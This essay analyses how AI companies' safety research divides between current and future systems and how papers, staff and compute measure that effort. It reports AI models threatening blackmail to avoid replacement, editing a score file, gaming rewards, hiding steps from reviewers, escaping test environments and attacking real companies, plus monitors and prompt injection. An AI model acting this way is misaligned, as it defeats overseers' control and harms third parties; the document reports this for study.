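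Anthropic's study of agentic misalignment is best sorted as future-system. Anthropic knew of no case of agentic misalignment in real use, by its own models or anyone else's, so the answer to the first sorting question is no. The answer to the second is less obvious. Anthropic presented the study as an early warning about models in more autonomous roles. Developers were still building towards this kind of autonomy, and the researchers described the scenario as a hypothetical future use, although a company could give such a role to a model it already has.

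*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from July 2026, is harder to classify. It introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for turning a model's internal state into a list of words. A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the internal state would alter the final layer's state, both at the same point in the text and at later points. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to separate what the state generally disposes the model to output from its effect in a particular prompt. To interpret the internal state at a given moment, they apply this average to it and then run the model's normal output step, which gives a ranked list of the words that the state makes more likely.

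Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, reports that the activity the lens picks out makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal processing. When the researchers removed this activity, the model still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

The researchers also repeated the blackmail scenario with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never made the threat. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to such words, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour had apparently depended partly on signs that the situation was a test. If that is common, a better score on a known scenario is weak evidence that a newer model is safer.

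The paper's main result explains a computation and doesn't concern a particular failure. Its introduction recommends the lens for auditing models without singling out more capable ones. The answer to both sorting questions is therefore no, and the paper stays unsorted. Someone who sorted by the paper's examples might classify it as current-model. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, a tester asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the file that held the score. Users had already encountered chatbots that claimed to have done work they hadn't done, so a paper about that failure alone would be current-model.

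In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do part of a safety researcher's job. They chose ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, power-seeking and jailbreaks (prompts worded to get a model to comply with a harmful request). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried each one on a small model for about half an hour.

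The agents looked for methods that closed as much as possible of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one of the tests scored zero overall, and the agents could not do well by mastering a single test. For each of the ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen.

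For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

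Chen and colleagues required only that a deployed model might plausibly show each failure, not that people had already seen it, though they have seen most of the ten. On the second question, the paper begins by saying that AI agents will probably become superhuman at various intellectual tasks. But in that passage the more capable systems are the ones doing the research, not the ones with faults to correct. The paper also distinguishes its ten failures from problems that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight. On the stricter reading, it therefore counts as research on current models.

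### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports work with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for hidden misalignment. The researchers could not observe scheming directly, so they measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They wrote a short set of principles against deception and trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about the principles before acting. They tested the models on 26 evaluations that other researchers had built independently. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

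OpenAI also tested the training on conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, where a typical deception is to claim to have fixed some code without having done so. The rate of deception fell from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent, a drop of 55 per cent, while o3's covert actions fell by 97 per cent. The training therefore did less to reduce the deception that users encountered than the covert actions that researchers had simulated, although OpenAI warns against a direct comparison because it measured the two rates differently.

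This training can remove scheming or teach a model to hide it, and both outcomes look the same from outside. After the training, the models also showed more signs of recognising tests. When the researchers removed a model's written reasoning about being tested, covert actions became more common, much as blackmail did in Anthropic's later experiment.

OpenAI calls seriously harmful scheming a future risk category and says it has no evidence that deployed models could suddenly begin it. It expects the danger to grow as AI systems take on longer and more important tasks. By that description, the paper concerns future systems. A reader who gave equal weight to the ChatGPT test would classify it as "both", because OpenAI names simple deception as one of the most common failures in current use. If a table allows only one answer, the classification should be based on the headline result.

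OpenAI's research on users' emotional well-being is much easier to classify. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) concerns current models, because people had already reported unhealthy attachments to chatbots and the abstract mentions no later systems. The researchers ran an automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, surveyed over 4,000 users, and ran a randomised trial in which close to 1,000 people used ChatGPT under different conditions for 28 days. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. The effects of talking to ChatGPT by voice varied with the user's initial emotional state and total time spent using it. The paper is dated April 2025, a month after the end of the sample in which Strauss and colleagues found no company research on relationships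 with AI products.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* described an update to improve how ChatGPT responds to users in distress. More than 170 mental health experts helped, and OpenAI reported 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of what it wanted. According to The Decoder, the share of satisfactory responses rose from 27 to 92 per cent for prompts about psychosis, from 77 to 91 per cent for suicide, and from 50 to 97 per cent for emotional dependence. These figures amount to falls of 89, 61 and 94 per cent in unsatisfactory responses, so the 65 to 80 per cent range presumably comes from a different measurement. OpenAI notes in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card that it made the tests deliberately difficult and that the error rates don't represent average use. This work also concerns current models, though a count limited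 to research papers would leave it out.

### Google DeepMind

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The plan concerns a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, which Shah and colleagues think developers could plausibly build by 2030. It covers only incidents serious enough to do significant damage to humanity. Developers cannot wait to see such an incident before deciding how to prevent it, so they have to prepare without clear evidence of the abilities that would cause one, a problem Shah and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma".

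The Google DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues is the clearest future-system paper among the examples, but many of the measures it proposes are already familiar. To prevent misuse, Google DeepMind would train models to refuse harmful requests, monitor use with classifiers, and limit dangerous abilities to approved users. Shah and colleagues prefer measures that developers can quickly add to existing training methods, because AGI might arrive soon. Research that puts the plan into practice can therefore count as current-model research. An example would be a paper that tested one of these classifiers on a present-day chatbot and never mentioned AGI.

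Safety evaluations have two uses in the plan. Google DeepMind defines the level of ability at which serious misuse becomes possible and links it to a score on a set of tests. A low score supports the claim that the current model cannot cause severe harm. Forecasts of when a model will reach the threshold help the company prepare safeguards in time. An evaluation paper might serve both uses, and its classification under the two-question rule would depend on whether it mentioned the second use.

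### Meta

Meta's examples are protective tools. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced a filter, based on Meta's Llama 2 model, that checks both a user's prompt and a chatbot's reply against a list of risks. Meta released the filter for others to adapt. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) described a new version, Llama Guard 3, and Prompt Guard, a much smaller model that detects jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model has to process). When Llama Guard 3 checked both prompts and replies, the rate at which Llama 3 refused harmless requests rose by 102 per cent.

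*LlamaFirewall* (2025) extends this protection to AI agents. It combines a newer version of Prompt Guard with a tool that scans code for security flaws. A third, experimental tool reads an agent's written reasoning for signs that a prompt injection has taken control or that the agent's goals have gone wrong. Meta was already using LlamaFirewall in its products and services.

The paper concerns current models, because prompt injection and insecure code were known problems by April 2025 and the abstract makes no claim about more capable systems. The check on reasoning is a partial exception. It applies to agents that follow a stranger's hidden instructions, which is a current problem, but also to agents with harmful aims of their own, which OpenAI and Anthropic were still treating as mostly a future problem.

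These papers don't show whether Meta also publishes research on more capable systems. Strauss and colleagues seem to have found no company papers on chatbot filters in their study, but *Llama Guard*, a Meta paper from December 2023, is about such filters. They may have missed it because they didn't search Meta's website.

The table sorts the main works from 2025 and 2026.

| Work | Had people seen the failure in use? | Is the result meant for more capable systems? | Sorted as |
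|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on agentic misalignment | No | Yes, on a broad reading | Future-system |
| *Verbalizable Representations* | No particular failure | Not stated in the introduction | Unsorted |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, for most of the ten | No, on the stricter reading | Current-model |
| OpenAI on scheming | No, for harmful scheming | Yes | Future-system |
| Phang and colleagues | Yes | Not stated in the abstract | Current-model |
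| OpenAI on sensitive conversations | Yes | No | Current-model |
| Shah and colleagues | No | Yes | Future-system |
| *LlamaFirewall* | Yes, for most of the risks | Not stated in the abstract | Current-model |

### How the forecasts fared

A few examples can show that companies are working on a topic, but not how much that work has grown. On this limited evidence, the forecast about AI-assisted research was the most accurate. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues cited OpenAI's use of GPT-4 to explain the neurons of an older model. Two years later, the agents in Chen and colleagues' study chose research directions, wrote the code and improved on one another's results. They performed no better when they started with a human researcher's idea. However, it helped that they were working on failures that existing tests can measure, and many of the problems expected from future systems lack such tests.

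The forecast for honesty also looks right. OpenAI trained its models against deception and published the results, although Delaney and colleagues had suspected that companies might keep such research private. Three of the ten failures that Chen and colleagues chose concern honesty in a broad sense: deception, hallucination and the concealment of uncertainty.

Research on power-seeking appeared sooner than the reasoning behind Delaney and colleagues' forecast implied. They expected companies to have a stronger incentive to study it once AI systems began to seek power in worrying ways. But Anthropic published its blackmail study before it knew of any real case, and a strong result from a simulation was apparently enough incentive.

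The forecast for unlearning is the most doubtful. Shah and colleagues agree that removing a dangerous ability altogether would be ideal, but say that a technical solution has "remained elusive" and that removal may damage too many useful abilities to be practical. This is only one document, and other teams may be more optimistic, but the forecast was based partly on Google DeepMind's recent papers, so the company's doubts are stronger evidence against it than another company's would be.

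Control had no papers in the 2024 set, but Shah and colleagues make it one of their two lines of defence against misaligned models.

Anthropic continued to work on model organisms, one of the categories that Delaney and colleagues expected to stay small. In the July 2026 interpretability paper, researchers tried the Jacobian lens on a model trained to write subtly sabotaged code. Even on ordinary programming requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud". A second model organism had learned to exploit the biases of reward models. A count that assigns each paper to one category would miss this work, because the paper is mainly about interpretability.

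Google DeepMind's plan fits the other two forecasts. Shah and colleagues leave out harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, because preventing them often requires new norms or institutions. They accept that some approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees of safety, but doubt that those approaches will be ready in time. These passages suggest that the obstacles Delaney and colleagues identified were still there in 2025, though they don't show that the developers have published nothing on multi-agent safety or safety by design.

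### When a future failure becomes a current one

In 2024, safety research mostly treated agents acting outside their permitted scope as a problem for future systems. OpenAI still called harmful scheming a future risk in September 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their cyberattack abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

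A paper written now on the same kind of failure would get a yes to the first question, so it would count as current-model, or as both if its authors also meant the result to apply to more capable systems. The failure should now be treated as one that has been observed, even though agents in a test are arguably not "in use". The test failed to contain them, and their target was a real company, unlike the fictional firm in Anthropic's blackmail scenario.

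The break-in changes the classification of only some papers about misbehaving agents. Blackmailing an executive to avoid replacement is a different failure from hacking a company to learn about a test, so a paper on blackmail would need a real case of its own to count as research on current models. The incident may move some multi-agent research into that category, since the agents exchanged messages and files as they worked. Delaney and colleagues saw the difficulty of working out which developer was to blame as the main obstacle to such research, but that difficulty didn't arise here because all the agents were OpenAI's.

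Milder rule-breaking had also become a practical problem for researchers. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 agent runs, and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, some built training data that imitated the test, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer.

### What the moving line does to a trend

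Once people have seen a failure in use, the answer to the first question changes permanently from no to yes. If researchers kept studying the same topics in the same proportions, the share of papers concerning only future systems would tend to fall as more of the feared failures occurred. It would hold steady only if researchers kept moving on to failures nobody had yet seen.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the companies publish 100 safety papers in 2024, of which 50 deal with known product faults, 20 with agents acting outside their permitted scope, and 30 with failures that nobody has yet seen by the end of 2026. In the second half of 2026 they publish another 100, split 40, 30 and 30 across the same topics. Every paper on the last two topics states an aim for more capable systems, and the count includes only purely future-system papers.

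| How the papers are sorted | 2024 | Late 2026 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| By what people had seen when each paper appeared | 50% | 30% | −20 points |
| By what people had seen at the end of 2024 | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| By what people had seen at the end of 2026 | 30% | 30% | 0 points |

The same 200 papers can show a fall, a rise or no change in the share of research on future systems, depending on where the line between current and future systems is drawn. The companies in this example did more work on misbehaving agents and less on familiar faults, which would have raised the share by ten points if the line had stayed where it was in 2024. Moving the line lowered it by 30 points. A reader who saw only the first row might conclude that the companies had lost interest in future systems, when they had increased their work on a problem that has since appeared in current models.

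Sorting by publication date is useful because it shows whether researchers were working on a failure before or after it occurred, and those who anticipated a problem keep the credit. But it can be unfair to work that takes a long time. Research that began in January 2026 as a study of a future danger would lose that label if it appeared in August.

A fixed date makes it easier to see whether the topics have changed, but the share of papers counted as future-system research depends on the date chosen. An early date also becomes less suitable over time. In the second row, for example, a paper from late 2026 that helps companies contain the agents they already run still counts as future-system research. The earlier tables of conference papers have this weakness because they count topics such as scheming as future-system in every year up to 2026.

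Judging older papers by what is current at a later date can be just as misleading. If someone re-sorted the 80 papers from the 2024 mapping today and counted power-seeking as a current problem because of the Hugging Face break-in, moving the three papers on power-seeking would cut the narrowest future-system share from 7.5 to 3.75 per cent. The lower figure would poorly describe the companies' work in 2024, when their researchers had hardly any real cases to study.

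Anyone reporting a trend should therefore give the share by publication date and the share by at least one fixed date. The difference between them shows how much of the apparent change comes from events and how much from the choice of topics.

The inclusive count, which adds papers that concern both current and future systems, avoids part of the problem. It includes any paper whose authors say their result is meant for more capable systems, whether or not anyone has seen the failure. In the invented example, the inclusive share would rise from 50 to 60 per cent despite the break-in. But authors may stop mentioning future systems once a failure is serious enough to justify the research by itself. If 20 of the 30 later papers on wayward agents no longer mentioned future systems, the inclusive share would be 40 per cent, even though the experiments were the same.

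## Safety work that research papers do not show

A count of papers can measure the share of published research that concerns future systems, but not the share of a company's safety effort, in staff time or computing power, that goes to them. The two shares are equal only if a month of work on future systems yields as many papers as a month of work on current models.

### From a share of papers to a share of effort

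Let *e* be the future-system share of a company's safety effort, *p* the chance that it publishes a piece of future-system work, and *q* the chance that it publishes a piece of current-model work. The future-system share of its papers is then:

*ep* / (*ep* + (1 − *e*)*q*)

A hypothetical company has 100 safety projects of equal size, 20 on future systems and 80 on current models. If 60 per cent of the future-system projects and 15 per cent of the others become papers, the company publishes 12 papers on each subject. Future systems then account for half of its papers but only 20 per cent of its effort. All publication rates in this section, including these, are invented.

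The formula can also be rearranged to give the share of effort as *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*), where *s* is the published share and *r* is *p* divided by *q*. The table shows the results for four of the shares calculated earlier for the 80 papers in the 2024 mapping.

| Published share | Effort if both kinds are equally likely to be published | Effort if future-system work is four times as likely | Effort if future-system work is half as likely |
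|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7.5% | 7.5% | 2% | 14% |
| 35% | 35% | 12% | 52% |
| 74% | 74% | 42% | 85% |
| 85% | 85% | 59% | 92% |

Even under the sorting rule that gives 35 per cent, the share of effort could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 52 per cent, depending on the publication rates.

The rates at which a company publishes future-system work and other safety work affect the share of its papers about future systems only through their ratio. If two companies do the same mix of work, and one publishes 60 per cent of its future-system work and 15 per cent of the rest while the other publishes 4 per cent and 1 per cent, future systems will make up the same share of each company's papers. A secretive company's papers can therefore represent its effort accurately, provided it publishes the same proportion of both kinds of work.

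Real projects also differ in size, so it is safer to read *p* and *q* as papers per unit of effort. A team of 30 that maintains a filter may write one paper in a year, while a team of three studying a model's internal computations writes four. The second team has produced 40 times as many papers per person, though neither has hidden anything.

A change in publication policy can also look like a change in research direction. Suppose a company devotes 20 per cent of its safety work to future systems and the rest to current models. It publishes 60 per cent of its future-system work and 30 per cent of its current-model work, so future systems make up 33 per cent of what it publishes. If it then publishes only 15 per cent of its current-model work, that share rises to 50 per cent, even though nobody has changed projects.

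### What companies have reason to withhold

Delaney and colleagues saw this problem in their own data and gave several reasons why a company might not publish, including that the details of a defence can help attackers get round it. They consider mechanistic interpretability fairly harmless to publish, but think some research on robustness against attack is safer kept private. This difference could easily distort the ranking of topics. If the companies had published half of their interpretability work and a quarter of their robustness work, the mapping's 19 interpretability papers would represent 38 pieces of research, and its 10 robustness papers would represent 40.

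Safety research can also make a model more capable, in which case publishing it helps competitors. This probably discourages publication of current-model work more than future-system work, since a method that already improves a product has obvious commercial value, while a proposal for supervising superhuman systems has little until it works. But a scalable oversight method that worked well would be valuable immediately, and a company might stop publishing on it for that reason.

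Delaney and colleagues mention two more reasons why safety work may go unpublished. The first is national security, a concern when foreign governments could use the research. This may affect tests of dangerous abilities more than research on how politely chatbots respond. The second is the effort of writing a paper. An engineer who fixes a fault in a product can move on to the next one, whereas a researcher on a long-term problem may have little except the paper to show for a year's work.

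Strauss and colleagues, who concentrate on harm from products, argue that companies have economic reasons not to investigate or publicise anything that might put off customers or attract regulators, and that releasing records of how people use a system may expose its developer to lawsuits. This could explain why they found no company papers on addiction to AI products, but they would also have found none if the companies had done no research on the subject. Companies do publish some sensitive research. OpenAI published the study of emotional use of ChatGPT by Phang and colleagues, and Anthropic publishes on model organisms despite the legal risk that Delaney and colleagues saw in them.

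The best evidence of withheld research comes from inside Google DeepMind. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder to publish research, citing seven current and former scientists there (recounted in The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The new rules imposed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release papers that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini models look bad (account reproduced in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*).

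Reluctance to publish results that make Gemini look bad should mostly affect research on current models, because people are using the product at fault. It could also affect some papers on future systems. Anthropic's blackmail experiment, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash did as badly as any other model, would have been awkward for Google DeepMind to publish. A general plan for AGI, such as the one by Shah and colleagues that Google DeepMind published the same year, gives competitors few technical secrets and reveals no fault in Gemini. An embargo also delays papers, so any count will miss some from the last six months it covers.

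Google DeepMind's output may have changed again since then. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* summarises a July 2026 Financial Times report that Google was overhauling DeepMind's research strategy. Most of the original authors on the papers about AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had moved to other work within a year. If DeepMind publishes less science as a result, safety will make up a larger share of its papers even if it does no more safety research.

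A count limited to papers leaves out safety research that developers publish on blogs. OpenAI said in its survey response for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it was sharing more unfinished safety research, partly through an alignment blog launched in December. Topics on the blog include training agents to report their own misbehaviour and finding unknown kinds of misalignment in real use. Anthropic has a similar blog, the *Alignment Science Blog*, which includes a recent post on how to make simulated audits of a coding agent harder to tell from real use.

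Together, these reasons make papers more likely to overstate the companies' effort on future systems than to understate it. The robustness and product-harm arguments support this conclusion, as does one of the two reported sensitivities at Google DeepMind. But these reasons are mostly arguments about motives, plus one account of one company's rules. They make a ratio of *p* to *q* above one plausible, but they don't support any particular figure, such as the four used in the table.

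### System cards, filters and monitoring

A good deal of safety work appears in system cards, which Strauss and colleagues excluded from their count. For example, OpenAI introduced "dynamic" tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in the system card for GPT-5.3-Instant. Earlier tests scored a single reply at the end of a fixed conversation. In the dynamic tests, a simulated user responds to each of the model's replies, so the conversation can go wrong gradually, as real ones do. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that these tests are now part of every launch.

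Counting system cards would be a poor way to measure safety work, because companies issue them irregularly. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. On 2 April a spokesperson said that the model had been tested before release and that a report was coming, but a week later Google still had not published it. If Google's statement was accurate, the testing had left no public record. OpenAI had issued the card for its Deep Research tool weeks late. Even a published card may include little about tests by outsiders. OpenAI told the institute that pre-release results are confidential unless it approves their publication, and that some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private. Google DeepMind publishes its own summaries of outside tests and has the final say over what they contain.

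Anthropic also issues a risk report every three to six months. The August 2026 edition runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and would count as one paper at most. It covers both kinds of problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The risk report also disclosed that filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build biological weapons had not covered 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. This was a failure of deployment, and a research paper on how well the filters work could be accurate without revealing it.

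Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes in unusual detail safety work that produces no papers. In early April the company's security team began a general hardening of its defences. Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to be a target for well-funded attackers, and the company's use of autonomous agents had outgrown its existing controls. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left the training of new models to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before resuming its previous work, and most had met them by early summer.

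That spring Anthropic also repaired its reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns a score during training. In February it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was gaming a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. In April the company stopped all changes to the environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for faults such as rewarding a model for cheating, and reinstated them only after repairing them.

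Anthropic did more safety work in the summer, after finding that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to break out of a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved the riskiest tests into better-isolated environments and asked outside testers to take precautions, such as confirming that a task can be solved before giving it to a model.

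The same post reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments known to invite cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. The company's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree. The details are in a post on the Alignment Science Blog, so a count that accepted blog posts would include this experiment, but not the 150 engineers, the month of repairs or the classifier.

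This work is as mixed as the papers when sorted by the same two questions. Anthropic had already seen cheating in training, so the repairs count as current-model work on the first question. The security effort is harder to classify because it began before Anthropic knew about the break-ins and was meant to prepare for more capable models and stronger attackers. Some of the work that papers leave out therefore addressed problems that had not yet occurred, which weakens the case that papers overstate effort on future systems.

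OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that one of its most capable models reviews what its internal coding agents do, including their written reasoning and tool use. The model alerts staff when an agent may be acting against a user's wishes or breaking security rules. This is close to control research, on which Delaney and colleagues found no papers up to July 2024. Two years later, OpenAI was running such a system on all its standard internal coding agents and had described it in a public post.

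None of this activity shows that the safeguards work. Anthropic's earliest break-in took place in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It acknowledges that in most evaluations it had checked only a sample of the records, and only after the evaluation was over. Anthropic wrote in September that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it had since added tests for it. One of them examines how the model responds to a faulty security exercise with no legitimate solution.

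Incident response is even further from research. After complaints in 2025 about GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model and restored the earlier version. It told the Future of Life Institute that it can roll back a model worldwide and that it keeps staff on call for such events. The withdrawal probably did more for users that week than any paper on sycophancy, but it produced nothing to publish except an account of what had gone wrong.

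### Staff

Staff numbers would avoid the publication problem if the companies disclosed them. The Future of Life Institute asked each company to list its technical safety teams and the number of full-time researchers and engineers in each. It also asked them to separate immediate product safety, such as RLHF and filters, from forward-looking research, such as model organisms and interpretability. Full answers would have given something close to the share of safety staff working on future systems. This division resembles the rule that gave 35 per cent for the 2024 mapping, which counted interpretability but not human feedback.

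None of the four frontier developers gave the size of its safety teams. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, including interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluations and work against scheming. Anthropic named its alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team and safeguards groups, and said there were more. Meta named one team for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment, and another for AI security. The published table has no answer from Google DeepMind. Only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a team size, "10+", for its product safety team.

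OpenAI set up its superalignment team in 2023 to work on controlling superhuman AI. The team had about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). If Anthropic's 150 engineers each spent two months on security, reliability and privacy, which is only a guess, their work came to 25 person-years, as much as the superalignment team would do in a year. This compares only the amount of work, since reliability and privacy work may have little to do with the safety problems discussed here.

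Team sizes also depend on how a company groups its staff. When OpenAI reassigned the remaining superalignment staff within the company, the team's size fell to zero, but some of its members may have continued similar research. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals in security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and warns that many of them need people from many departments. Counting only safety team staff would leave most of those people out.

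Counts of published papers lag behind staff departures. Fortune (2024) listed Collin Burns and Steven Bills among the safety researchers who had left OpenAI by that August. Their work on weak-to-strong supervision and on explaining neurons dates from 2023, within the period the 2024 mapping covers, so it would still count as OpenAI research after they left. Job advertisements show a company's plans earlier. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI, which researchers could sort by type of safety work. But an advertised post may stay empty or turn into a different job.

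### Computing power

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. Its immediate goal was to build an automated researcher, roughly as able as a human one, that could take over alignment work. OpenAI planned to develop a way of training such a system, check the result, and test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. It described this as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, so the promised compute was almost by definition for work on future systems.

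Half a dozen people familiar with the superalignment team's work told Kahn that its computing budget never came close to 20 per cent, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity. In April 2026, The New Yorker reported that four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its actual resources at between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's computing power, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Members of the team believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Tech Brew reports the same range.

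These sources are anonymous, and some may have spoken to both publications. Still, their accounts agree that the team got far less than a fifth. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

The promise was so vague that it is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how to calculate the 20 per cent. It might have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year, which ends in July 2027. In the announcement, OpenAI also dedicated the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute, so a small budget for one team doesn't prove that the total was small.

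In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI described the promise more broadly, saying that the 20 per cent had always been meant for safety work across the company. That might include running a filter on ChatGPT conversations, which would not have counted under the original wording. Checking every conversation of a popular product could use a great deal of computing power, so OpenAI could meet the broader commitment mainly with work on current models. The 20 per cent is therefore not a reliable measure of the share devoted to future systems.

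The computing power OpenAI promised has also become a smaller share of the company's total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had capacity equivalent to 103,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about 20,600, which is 1.2 per cent of the 2025 capacity, or 2.4 per cent of the roughly half that OpenAI used for research and training that year. The true amount promised could be higher, because the computing power OpenAI had "secured" by July 2023 may have included chips it had ordered but not yet received, but keeping the promise in full would still have required only a small part of what OpenAI has now.

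A shortage of computing power can change what papers contain without changing how many are published. The superalignment team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* in December 2023, but a source told Kahn that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The paper counts as one of the 80 regardless of how much of OpenAI's computing power the team had.

Computing power is also an unreliable measure of research effort, because some projects need much less of it than others. Theoretical work needs almost none, and experiments on small models, such as those of Chen and colleagues, need little. A company that put half its safety researchers on such projects might use only a tiny fraction of its chips for them, and someone looking only at chip use would conclude that it had neglected this work.

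Measures of staff and computing power both leave out research that a company pays others to do. OpenAI has given $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute, partly to support ideas that researchers can pursue outside the large companies. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that it has budgeted $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health. Most papers from these grants will have first authors at universities and other institutions, so they won't count as OpenAI's under Delaney and colleagues' rule or under fractional authorship.

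## What the distribution says about priorities

Papers record only part of a company's effort, but people still use them to argue about developers' priorities. The same counts can be used to accuse companies of studying whatever is profitable, worrying too much about catastrophe, or worrying about it too little. The developers' own statements suggest a fourth view, that they prepare for later models by working on today's.

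### Companies favour what pays

Delaney and colleagues counted papers in 11 categories, but they did not treat the counts as a direct measure of a company's interest. For each category, they also asked what a company would gain from the research in reputation, dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Reputation includes the ability to hire good staff and to escape blame for a large accident.

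| Incentive | RLHF | Safety by design |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Chatbots give fewer offensive replies, so there are fewer embarrassing incidents | Speculative, long-term research gets little public attention |
| Regulation | Models produce less of what the law may prohibit, such as hate speech or advice on committing crimes | Governments can't easily require research that may fail, though they might require its results if it succeeded |
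| Usefulness | Models respond to what the user meant, which is the largest benefit | Current products gain little, and the first demonstrably safe systems may be less capable |

The counts fit this contrast, with 31 papers on human feedback and two on safety by design. Other categories fit less well. Interpretability has 19 papers, even though customers hardly notice it, its economic benefits are indirect, and a company might fear that progress would hasten rules requiring AI decisions to be explainable. Delaney and colleagues point out that such work impresses the technical people a company wants to hire, which may partly explain the count. Honest AI, which they think would be extremely valuable commercially, has only three papers, perhaps because companies keep profitable research to themselves. But the counts don't test the commercial explanation if a large count is taken as support for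 it and a small one can always be attributed to secrecy.

Delaney and colleagues also left the companies' values out of the analysis. They note that all three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI, but they could not tell how this would affect the choice between categories, and they thought profit might matter more as the financial stakes grew. Leaving values out is reasonable in a forecast, but it means they never compared the commercial explanation with the most obvious alternative, that the companies' values explain their priorities.

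A separate question is whether profitable safety research improves safety much. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general capability. Their paper's title, *Safetywashing*, refers to presenting capability improvements as advances in safety.

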